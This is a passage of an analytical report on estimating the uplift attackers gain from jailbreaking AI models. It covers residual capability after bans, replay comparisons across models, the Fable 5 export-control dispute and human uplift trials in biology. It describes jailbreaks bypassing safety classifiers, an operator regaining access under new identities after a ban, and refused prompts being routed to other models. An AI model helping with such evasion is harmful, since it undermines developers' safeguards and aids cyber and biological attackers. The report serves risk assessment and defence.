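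Suppose an attacker leaves with 12 confirmed flaws (an invented number) that follow the RAND pattern. About nine would still be useful after 18 months, and about three after nine and a half years. On average, other people would find and disclose fewer than one of them in the first year.

These lifespans are probably too long for 2026. The RAND data predate AI systems that can search software around the clock, and if GTG-10007 can find a dozen candidates in a month, manufacturers and other attackers can run similar searches on the same products. If the average life fell to one year (again an invented figure) and the chance of discovery stayed constant over time, about three of the 12 flaws would remain useful after 18 months instead of nine. An assessor should therefore give a range of lifespans and adjust it for each product. Flaws in a widely used product that many people are examining will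 probably disappear sooner than flaws in an obscure industrial device.

A repair also protects only those who install it. Anthropic found attackers rushing to exploit newly repaired flaws at organizations that had not yet updated their systems, and unpatched devices were among the familiar entry points in its cases. The attacker's collection may therefore stop working against a well-run bank months or years before it stops working against a small hospital.

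An attacker's lead from a jailbreak can also narrow as others catch up. By September 2026, publicly available attack frameworks such as PentAGI reproduced much of the structure behind the GTG-1002 campaign. A group that built its own framework in 2025 can still use it, but its advantage over a group that downloads one has shrunk. This reduces the lasting uplift from the original jailbreak, but it doesn't make victims safer, because the attacker's actual capability stays the same or grows.

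Open-weight models still lag behind in weapons software. In Anthropic's simulated drone tests, the open-weight model Kimi K3 hit its target on 1.6 percent of launches across all the settings, compared with 20 percent for Claude Opus 5. Guidance software may also stay useful longer than a software flaw, because it relies on the physics of flight, which no patch can change, although a target can adopt new jamming or other defenses.

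### Repairing the jailbreak and removing the gain

A developer can fix a jailbreak in a day and still leave the attacker with most of what they gained. The table shows which further steps could reduce each part of that gain.

| What the attacker keeps | Effect of repairing the jailbreak | What could reduce the remaining gain |
|---|---|---|
| Finished tools and malware | Ends the model's help with repairs and new versions | Security products that detect them, or changes to the systems they target |
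| Stolen credentials and hidden access | None on access already obtained | Victims cancel credentials, remove accounts the attacker created and check their backups |
| Unknown software flaws | Makes it harder to find more with this model | Manufacturers repair the flaws and users install the updates |
| Offline software and local models | None on copies already in use | Seizure of the computers, or loss of the people who maintain them |
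| Skill and saved instructions | None on what the attacker has learned or stored | New defenses that make the methods obsolete |

Most of these steps depend on people other than the developer, but the developer's logs can help those people act. If Claude found a flaw for an attacker, for example, Anthropic may have a record of the flaw that it can share with the manufacturer. A repair would make the exploit less useful to the original attacker and to anyone who had bought or copied it. It would also reduce the damage more than blocking the prompt that led to the discovery.

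Even the loss of access may be temporary, so an estimate of residual capability that assumes a permanent ban can quickly become outdated. After Anthropic banned the accounts linked to the chikungunya platform in May 2026, the operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, and its customers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero-retention agreements.

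## What could the attacker have done without the jailbreak?

An attacker who keeps a working tool after a ban has gained little from the jailbreak if another model would have written the same tool. The assessor must therefore estimate how well the attacker would have done on the same project without the jailbroken model. Nobody can observe this directly, and the estimate depends heavily on which alternatives the assessor considers.

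### A formula for uplift

For a given actor, task and date, uplift is a difference between two chances:

uplift = chance of success with the jailbroken model − chance of success with the best alternative

Suppose a skilled criminal has a 30 percent chance of breaking into a particular hospital's network within a month using the jailbroken model, a 20 percent chance using the other tools he could get, and a 5 percent chance using no tools. The jailbroken model's uplift is 10 percentage points over the other tools and 25 points over no tools. A report that gives the uplift without naming the baseline can therefore mislead readers by a factor of 2.5.

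Often the assessor doesn't know what the criminal would have done. If there is a 60 percent chance that he would have used the other tools and a 40 percent chance that he would have used none, his overall chance without the jailbreak is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 percent, and the uplift is 16 points.

The actor matters as much as the baseline. A beginner whose chance rises from 1 percent to 20 percent (also invented) has gained more than a skilled criminal whose chance rises from 20 percent to 30, although the criminal is still more likely to get into the hospital. Reporting both chances as well as the difference is helpful. If the task is to start an epidemic, a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 is serious because it triples the chance, even though the difference is only 0.02 percentage points.

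Assessors can estimate these chances from expert judgment, from tests on other models, or from trials with human participants.

### Speed, scale and depth

The formula is less useful when the attacker would probably have succeeded anyway. If a gang is almost certain to rob some badly defended company this year, a jailbreak can't raise that chance much, but it might let the gang rob ten times as many companies. In such cases, the assessor can use speed, scale and depth, the three terms in Anthropic's definition of uplift.

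In one intrusion from its 2026 collection, Anthropic observed suspected ShinyHunters affiliates go from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic also believes AI has made unusual and obscure systems much easier for intruders to understand, which can increase depth, or how far into a target they can go.

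These figures don't show how much the jailbreak helped without a baseline for comparison. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and Anthropic doesn't say how long the same work would have taken with ordinary scripts. If it would have taken 40 hours, the jailbreak sped it up only slightly.

An assessor can make the formula account for speed and scale by adding a quantity and a deadline to the task. For example, the chance of robbing at least one company this year might be 97 percent with the model and 95 percent without it, while the chance of robbing 40 companies in two days might be 50 percent with it and 2 percent without it (invented figures). The assessor should base the quantity and deadline on what the attacker was trying to do, because basing them on what the attacker achieved would make the gain from the model look large in almost any incident.

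### Choosing the baseline

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the jailbreak | What the jailbreak unblocked | Overstates the gain, because it ignores every other source of help |
| Other commercial models | Whether the attacker could have switched to a competitor | Understates the gain if those models also need a jailbreak |
| Open-weight models | What the attacker could do even if every developer's safeguards held | Understates the gain if the attacker couldn't set one up |
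| Public tools and information | What AI added | Understates the gain for a beginner, who may not know how to use them |
| Hired experts | What money could have bought | Understates the gain if the attacker couldn't find, afford or trust them |

The best alternative is whichever of these, or combination of them, would have given this attacker the highest chance of success. For example, the attacker could have used a free scanner and a weaker model to explain the scanner's results.

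When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who fails to jailbreak Fable 5 may therefore still get an answer from Opus 4.8, in which case the jailbreak adds only the help Fable 5 would give beyond that answer.

The alternatives may need jailbreaks too. Suppose the skilled criminal's 20 percent chance depends on a competing model that he would manage to jailbreak only half the time, and he has no other tools. His chance without the first jailbreak is then 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 5 = 12.5 percent, and the uplift is 17.5 points instead of 10. FAR.AI found that the cost of jailbreaking leading models differed more than a hundredfold, so switching to another model may take an afternoon or exceed the attacker's budget. An attacker using an open-weight model can remove the safeguards permanently, but needs suitable hardware and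 some technical skill.

The assessor also has to ask whether this attacker would have used the alternative. Sometimes the assessor can tell from records that switching between models was already part of the attacker's routine. The hacker who broke into Mexican government systems used models from two companies, and the platform behind the chikungunya application could send refused prompts to another developer's model.

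When an attacker spends weeks getting past one model's safeguards even though a free model might have done the job, the effort is ambiguous evidence of uplift. It suggests that the attacker expected something better, but people also stay with a product because they know it or have never heard of the alternative. The chikungunya operator's quick return to Claude after the ban is similarly ambiguous, since opening new accounts may have been easier than rebuilding the platform around another model.

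### Replay comparison

In a replay comparison, an investigator gives the tasks from an incident to other models to see whether they can do them too. For example, if the logs show that a jailbroken model found a flaw in a widely used office program and wrote code to exploit it, the investigator could test whether other models can do the same.

1. Reconstruct the starting point. Give each model the files and information the attacker had before the discovery, and nothing the attacker learned from it.
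2. Choose models that the attacker could have used on that date, in the versions then available. A newer model may have read about the flaw during training.
3. Equalize the effort. Each model should get the same tools, running time, budget and number of attempts, with an operator about as skilled as the attacker. If the attacker refined the requests for three weeks and the investigator gives the alternative one afternoon, the alternative will look weaker than it is.
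4. Repeat each test, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.
5. Check whether each result works, using graders who don't know which model produced it.

An investigator learns almost nothing from a single attempt per model. Suppose, for illustration, that the jailbroken model succeeds in 60 percent of attempts and the alternative in 15 percent. With one attempt each, both would succeed 9 percent of the time and both would fail 34 percent of the time, so the investigator would see no difference 43 percent of the time, despite a true gap of 45 percentage points.

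Repetition can also make a weak model more useful. A model that finds the flaw in only 5 percent of attempts has a 95 percent chance of finding it at least once in 60 independent attempts. But the attacker then has to pick out the few correct answers from dozens of wrong ones. This may be easy for software, where a program can test each answer, but nearly impossible for a beginner with 60 laboratory protocols. Anthropic rates a jailbreak's capability gain lower when an expert has to sort good outputs from bad ones, and an investigator should do the same when rating the alternatives.

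#### Hidden hints

The investigator already knows the answer and can easily give part of it away to the model being tested. In April 2026, Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find previously unknown flaws in major software. The security company AISLE then tested small open-weight models on some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models it tried detected the main example, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One of the eight models cost only $0.11 per million tokens (pieces of text). Another small model recovered the core of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system.

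However, AISLE had isolated the relevant code first. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the cheaper models succeeded when given detailed context, including where to look and what kind of flaw to look for. Mythos Preview had to search for the relevant code, which is much harder than finding a flaw in code that has already been picked out.

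The objection holds for discovering unknown flaws, but an attacker sometimes has the same hints. When a vendor publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old and new versions to see which lines changed. AISLE's replay is a reasonable test of what small models could do for an attacker once a fix is public. To test whether the models can find unknown flaws, an investigator would give them the whole program without hints. The investigator would also give them the fixed version, because a model that reports the flaw there too is probably guessing.

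#### One output and a whole operation

Reproducing one output is also much easier than completing an attack. *CyberGym*, a test built from 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects, mainly measures whether AI agents can reproduce a flaw. That is difficult, but an intruder must also choose a target, get in, avoid detection and take something of value.

Small differences in success rate at each step compound over such a chain. In a hypothetical five-step operation, a model that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time would complete the whole operation 59 percent of the time, while a model that succeeds at each step 70 percent of the time would complete it 17 percent of the time. Replaying any single step would show a gap of only 20 points. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that AISLE's work and a similar report did not settle whether Mythos was still better at building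 exploits that attackers could deploy.

The replay can also overstate how much the attacker gained from the jailbreak. An attacker usually needs a way into the network, not a particular flaw. If no other model can find the flaw that was used, but several can find a different one that works just as well, the attacker gained little.

### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, one of the world's most capable models went offline for more than two weeks because of a dispute that was partly about a replay comparison. The dispute began when researchers demonstrated a jailbreak, and there is no public evidence that anyone used it to do harm.

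Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model available only to trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and a Claude Opus model on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. With the jailbreak, Fable 5 identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

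*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the jailbreak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials. A source at Anthropic told Axios that on June 12 the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. That evening, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models without a license, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

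#### The two positions

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the jailbreak gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

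Officials also blamed Anthropic's response. White House adviser David Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. In July, Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler testified that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). S&P Global's account of the hearing includes no findings from that evaluation. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) had already asked the department what principled distinctions, if any, it drew among advanced models.

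Nolan writes that the government also reportedly suspected a Chinese-linked group of having actually used the jailbreak, but that its evidence was unclear. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* could not establish which organization had supposedly gained access to Mythos, or how. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it, and the company's September collection of misuse cases states that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models.

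Anthropic argued in its defense that the jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the directive, it described the flaws as minor, relatively simple and already known. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same capability and could find such flaws without a bypass. According to Herrera and Nolan, officials rejected this argument and maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities.

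#### The replay

Anthropic published fuller results on June 30. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic tested at least eight models, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw.

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and also thought it showed routine defensive work. She noted that the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into test scripts. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence about the jailbreak, though they do show how much defenders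 value these models.

On this evidence, the uplift from the outputs in the Amazon report was close to zero. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many times it ran each model in the replay or whether it pointed the models to the relevant code. The other models' training data may also have included descriptions of the known flaws. The planted flaws are a better test because no model could have memorized them, but Anthropic doesn't report those results separately.

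A larger problem is that the tasks were too easy to separate the models. A test that even Haiku 4.5 passes can't show how much more Fable 5 might do. The government's claim was about Fable 5's full abilities, and the direct way to check it would be to use the same jailbreak on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. If Fable 5 found them too, officials would have been right to worry, however trivial Amazon's examples were. Anthropic states that the jailbreak exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it describes only replaying Amazon's examples. The officials gave no public example of a harder task that the jailbreak had unblocked.

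The two sides were therefore partly answering different questions. Anthropic's comparison is the right kind of evidence for a damage assessment, which estimates what a particular person obtained. It is weaker evidence about what the next person could obtain with the same jailbreak.

#### Lifting the controls

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 the department let a set of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, after evaluating what it called "diversion risks". Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. This side effect supports Moussouris' warning that any attempted fix would weaken the model for defenders, although she seems to have been too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could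 block the technique at all.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models, examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This finding is about how hard the safeguards are to bypass, not what an attacker gains by bypassing them, and the public learned of it from Anthropic. Still, if CAISI rated the old safeguards that highly, the Amazon technique is less likely to have unlocked everything they blocked.

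The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. The government could lift the controls without accepting Anthropic's replay, so its decision does not show who was right about the uplift.

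### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic uses Log4Shell as an example for its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, a draft system for rating jailbreak techniques. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a component that many programs use to log their activity. Finding it would have been valuable in December 2021 but adds nothing today.

The table applies the uplift formula to an attacker trying to break into one company that uses Log4j. All the figures are invented.

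| Situation | With the jailbroken model | With the best alternative | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021, before anyone else knows of the flaw | 60% | 2% | 58 points |
| A few weeks later, with attack code in public and the company still exposed | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Today, if the company has installed the repair | 2% | 2% | 0 points |
| Today, if the company never installed it | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

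The last two rows both have an uplift of zero, even though the flaw no longer helps anybody in one and helps everybody in the other. An uplift of zero therefore doesn't mean that the company is safe.

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available when someone scores the jailbreak. That works for deciding how urgently to fix a technique, but a damage assessment has to consider the tools available when the attacker used it. If an attacker stole data through Log4Shell before it became public, scanners that appeared later did not undo the theft. The assessor needs to estimate both how much the model's answer helped the attacker at the time and how useful it still is. Replaying a 2025 incident on the models of late 2026 would give only the second estimate, and could make a serious gain look trivial.

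### Can every developer point to the others?

If one developer can excuse its model by showing that other models do the same, every developer can. Jassy seems to have seen part of this problem. When he told Bessent about Fable 5, he stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

Suppose three developers each sell a model that would give the skilled criminal a 30 percent chance of success, and that he would have a 5 percent chance without any of them (invented figures). Together the three models add 25 percentage points to his chance of success, but each developer can truthfully report an uplift of zero because the criminal could have used either of the other two models.

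The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, divides such a joint effect by averaging what each model adds over every order in which the models could have appeared. Whichever model comes first adds 25 points and the other two add nothing. Each model comes first in a third of the orders, so its share is 25 ÷ 3, or about 8.3 points. This share is a convention for dividing responsibility and doesn't predict what would happen if one model disappeared.

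The same thing can happen gradually. If each new model raises the criminal's chance by three points over the best one before it, eight releases take him from 5 percent to 29 percent, even though no developer has added more than three points. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5 has a similar weakness. The company aims to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, so fewer flaws fall under the rule as competitors' models improve.

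The comparison with the attacker's best alternative still correctly estimates what would change if one developer repaired its model and the others did nothing, which may be very little. Moussouris similarly argues that the export controls harm defenders without impeding attackers, because foreign and open-weight models will match many of Fable 5's capabilities within months.

The excuse that an attacker could have used another model is stronger when that model is open-weight, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. When the alternative is a competitor's commercial model, the competitor could still fix the weakness, and if each company waits for the others to act, none has a reason to start.

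An assessor can deal with much of this by reporting two figures, one measured against the best alternative on the date of the incident and one against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available before any comparable model existed. In the three-developer example, these would be 0 and 25 points. Testing the jailbreak on other companies' models also helps, and CNAS proposes that the US government do this. If the same technique gets the same dangerous answer from several models, the uplift from each may be small, but all of their developers have a vulnerability to fix.

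## What do experiments with people say about the size of the gain?

Replaying an attacker's tasks on other models shows what those models can do, but it leaves out the person using them, who may misunderstand a correct answer or trust a wrong one. To include that person, researchers run uplift trials, in which they randomly give some participants an AI model and the others only ordinary resources, such as a search engine. They then compare how well the two groups do at a task that resembles part of a dangerous project.

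### How an uplift trial works

Logs show only how the attacker did with the model. A randomized trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. Because participants are assigned at random, the two groups should be about equally skilled and motivated, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the model.

The participants work on a proxy, a safer task that needs similar skills. Graders score the results without knowing who had access to the model, because a grader who expects the model to help might mark its users more generously.

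The term *uplift trial* doesn't specify a study's design or the quantity the study estimates, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label. A figure such as "four times better" means little until you know who took part, what the comparison group could use and what counted as success.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of hands-on work comes from Active Site, a nonprofit that tests how much AI helps people in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots.) Three of the tasks formed the core of a process for producing a virus. The participants had a fully equipped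 laboratory but no protocols, and they received training only in safety and in how to use an AI model.

Half of the participants could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models had their safety classifiers switched off, so the trial is a reasonable approximation of a jailbreak. Coordinators mixed the samples from both groups so that the staff who measured the results could not tell which group a sample came from.

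Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The models seem to have helped more with individual steps. In the cell culture task, 69 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and those with models succeeded about six days earlier. The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

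An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also compared novices with and without a model. It found no significant difference, but with only ten participants, it adds little evidence.

### What an insignificant result rules out

The difference between 5.2 and 6.6 percent is statistically insignificant, so chance alone could easily produce it, but this doesn't show that the models had no effect. Hong and colleagues estimate the ratio of the two success rates at 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without a model is 6.6 percent, the rate with one could plausibly be from about 2 to 17 percent.

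The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect when successes were so rare. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19 percent without a model and 40 percent with one, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if the model doubled the odds of success.

But the models of mid-2025 did not enable even a quarter of novices to complete this work in eight weeks. Four of the 77 people in the model group succeeded, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 13 percent for the group's success rate.

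Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened their planned one, so the estimate deserves somewhat less weight. It is still probably the best single estimate for novices doing laboratory work with models of that generation.

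### Why written tasks show larger gains

Trials done on a computer had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to several models were "4.16× more accurate" than those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, about three and a half times, which is still a large gain.

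The study is weaker than its narrow interval suggests. It had 57 participants, and the researchers randomly assigned only the 47 who did the programming and other long tasks. The other ten alternated between working with and without models. On one set of tasks the models gave no advantage, perhaps because everyone had received the key scientific paper. The models had their ordinary safeguards, and 90 percent of the participants who used the models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. A count of refusals would be stronger evidence, since someone can meet a refusal without mentioning it.

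Hong and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap between written and hands-on results. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. In one laboratory task, people with models ordered materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

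The way researchers score written work also matters. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Amazon in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Specialists graded the plans blind, but nobody tested whether they would work. Amazon counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people who had the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. Only the gain for radiological plans met this standard. After Amazon added safeguards, the model fell below the threshold in a second test.

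A model can give some real help and still be found to provide "no material uplift" under such a strict rule. For example, the operational parts of the chemical plans improved when people revised them with the model, but not by enough to count.

Someone who grades the model's answers in an attacker's logs can overestimate how much the attacker gained from them. In the Amazon trial, specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69 percent of the chemical cases, yet the chemical plans written with its help were not materially better than those written with a search engine. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. This gap between the model's answers and the user's results matters less when the model carries out the work itself, as it does in many cyberattacks.

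Trained biologists also do better on written tasks with a model's help. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training wrote a virology protocol. According to unofficial notes on the card titled *Section 2*, average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. Another summary of the card gives 0.37 and 0.64. In the *Section 2* notes, participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. If an attacker could have used Opus 4.6 anyway, this smaller gap between the two models is closer to what a jailbreak of Mythos Preview would add than the gap with the control group.

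Few trials use another model as the control. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that does, a small five-hour planning exercise that compared the company's open-weight model with Kimi K3 rather than with the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

| Trial | Participants and task | Model and safeguards | Control group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
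| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, laboratory work | Leading models of mid-2025, classifiers off | Internet | 5.2% succeeded with models, 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, computer tasks | Several models of 2025, ordinary safeguards | Internet | Accuracy about 17% with models, 5% without; odds ratio 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts, written plans | Pre-release model, before Amazon's added safeguards | Internet | Material gain in the radiological plans only |
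| Anthropic | PhD-level biologists, written protocol | Claude Mythos Preview | No model | Scores of 0.64–0.68 with the model, 0.27–0.37 without, depending on the summary |

There seems to be no comparable public trial for cyberattacks. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares the results of one IT professional, who was new to hacking competitions and used an AI agent, with those of entrants in a national competition who had no AI agent. Results from one skilled volunteer can't show how much a typical beginner gains. For cyber incidents, an assessor has to rely mostly on replay comparisons and the methods described at the end of this section.

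### From a trial to an incident

An assessor using a trial to estimate damage compares its participants and conditions with those of the incident. Suppose a graduate student with two years of laboratory experience jailbreaks a model in late 2026 and uses it for six months on a dangerous biology project. The table compares this incident with the Active Site trial. The student and all the figures for the incident are invented.

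| Feature | Active Site trial | Invented incident | Likely effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | At most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience | Two years | Unclear: the student can use advice better but needs less of it |
| Model | Mid-2025 | Late 2026 | Probably higher |
| Task | Separate exercises, with equipment and materials supplied | A complete project, including getting the equipment | Unclear |
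| Time | Eight weeks, four hours a day | Six months | Unclear: more time to use the model, but also to learn without it |
| Motivation | Paid volunteers | A person determined to succeed | Unclear: more persistence with or without the model |

The trial's pooled estimate is a ratio of 1.4. The assessor might multiply it by 1.5 because the model is newer, which gives 2.1. Anthropic now treats several of its models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with only basic technical training, so some upward adjustment seems reasonable, though its exact size is a guess.

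The assessor then widens the range for each mismatch. The trial's own interval extends by a factor of about 1.9 on either side of its estimate. Suppose the assessor thinks that the difference in models could throw the ratio off by a further factor of 2 in either direction, and each of the other four mismatches by a factor of 1.5. If these errors are independent, they combine through the squares of their logarithms:

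√(ln² 1.9 + ln² 2 + 4 × ln² 1.5) ≈ 1.24, and e^1.24 ≈ 3.5

The range therefore runs from about 0.6 (2.1 ÷ 3.5) to about 7.3 (2.1 × 3.5). If the student had a 10 percent chance of success without the model, the chance with it would be about 21 percent, but could plausibly be from 6 to 73 percent.

This range is so wide that an assessor can conclude very little from the trial alone, and it would be wider still if the errors tended to go in the same direction. Quoting only the trial's 1.4 would hide most of the uncertainty. Evidence from the case can narrow the range. For example, if the logs show that the student asked about a late stage of the project and already had results from the earlier stages, the lowest chances become less plausible.

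The control group in the Active Site trial had no AI, so the calculation estimates the gain over using the internet alone. If the student could have used a capable open-weight model, the jailbreak added less than the estimate.

Trials can also underestimate a practised attacker. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a co-author's lessons from the Active Site trial, including that such trials measure a model's ability together with the participants' ability to use it. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model diagnose a failed experiment. Someone who has spent weeks finding a jailbreak is probably more persistent in getting useful answers. However, the participants who used the models most did no better at cell culture than the rest, so heavier use alone may not help much.

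### The scientists in Anthropic's biological cases

Most public trials recruit novices, but the users in the five biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 were working scientists. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries, and calls all the work dual-use, meaning the same research could lead to a treatment or a weapon.

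| Case | What Claude did | Evidence about the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Research on the chikungunya virus | Edited research outputs after the classifier had blocked a grant application | The research continued after the ban; much of Claude's help was editorial |
| Bird flu research | Helped with study planning, data analysis and writing | Anthropic judged the gain limited and mostly clerical |
| Poxvirus grant application | Drafted the whole application, from the hypothesis to the statistical plan | About an hour of work with Claude Opus 5 |
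| Venom research | Helped to build a catalogue of venom compounds and software to optimize them | Research assistance, with a stated medical purpose |
| Toxin research | Helped with computational redesign and progress reports | Research assistance; the user asked for deliberately vague descriptions |

The trial with novices is a poor guide to how much these scientists could gain. The Active Site participants struggled mainly with laboratory skills, which a virologist already has. The bird flu researcher worked in a credible institution, and the group probably had physical access to samples of the virus. These scientists wanted Claude's help with planning, analysis and writing, the kind of work that showed the largest gains in computer-based trials.

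That doesn't make their uplift large. A virologist can write a grant application without AI, so the hour with Opus 5 may have saved weeks without making the research more likely to succeed. But the same improvement to a plan is worth more to someone who can carry it out. A novice with an excellent protocol may still fail at the first manual step, while a design problem that a model could solve might be the only thing holding up a trained team.

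Developers are also less certain about experts. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic considers the uplift limited for people who otherwise couldn't develop chemical or biological weapons, but is unsure how much the model might speed up experts.

*The Rice Blast Experiment Buried in Fable 5's Safety Report* (2026) describes a small study closer to this problem, in which Anthropic tested Fable 5 by pairing six biology PhDs with experts in using AI. Some of the biologists specialized in plant diseases and the others were general microbiologists. This design can show how much specialist knowledge still matters when everyone has the model, but not how much the model adds, because no team worked without it. Six teams are also too few for a precise answer.

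No public trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts in a physical laboratory. METR's post recommends piloting such studies now, but warns that expert teams are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the research is new. Until someone runs one, any claim about the uplift to a trained scientist has to be based on the logs, tests of the model and judgment.

### When no trial fits

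Commissioning a new trial after an incident is rarely practical. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out while the participants were in the laboratory. The assessor can instead ask specialists for structured estimates.

Each specialist first estimates, alone and in writing, the attacker's chance of success with and without the jailbroken model, giving a range and reasons for each estimate. The specialists then read one another's reasoning, preferably without names so that nobody defers to the most senior person, and revise their estimates. The assessor can take the median and report the spread.

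*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares such judgments with the results of the Active Site trial. Before the results came out, the team surveyed 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
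| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

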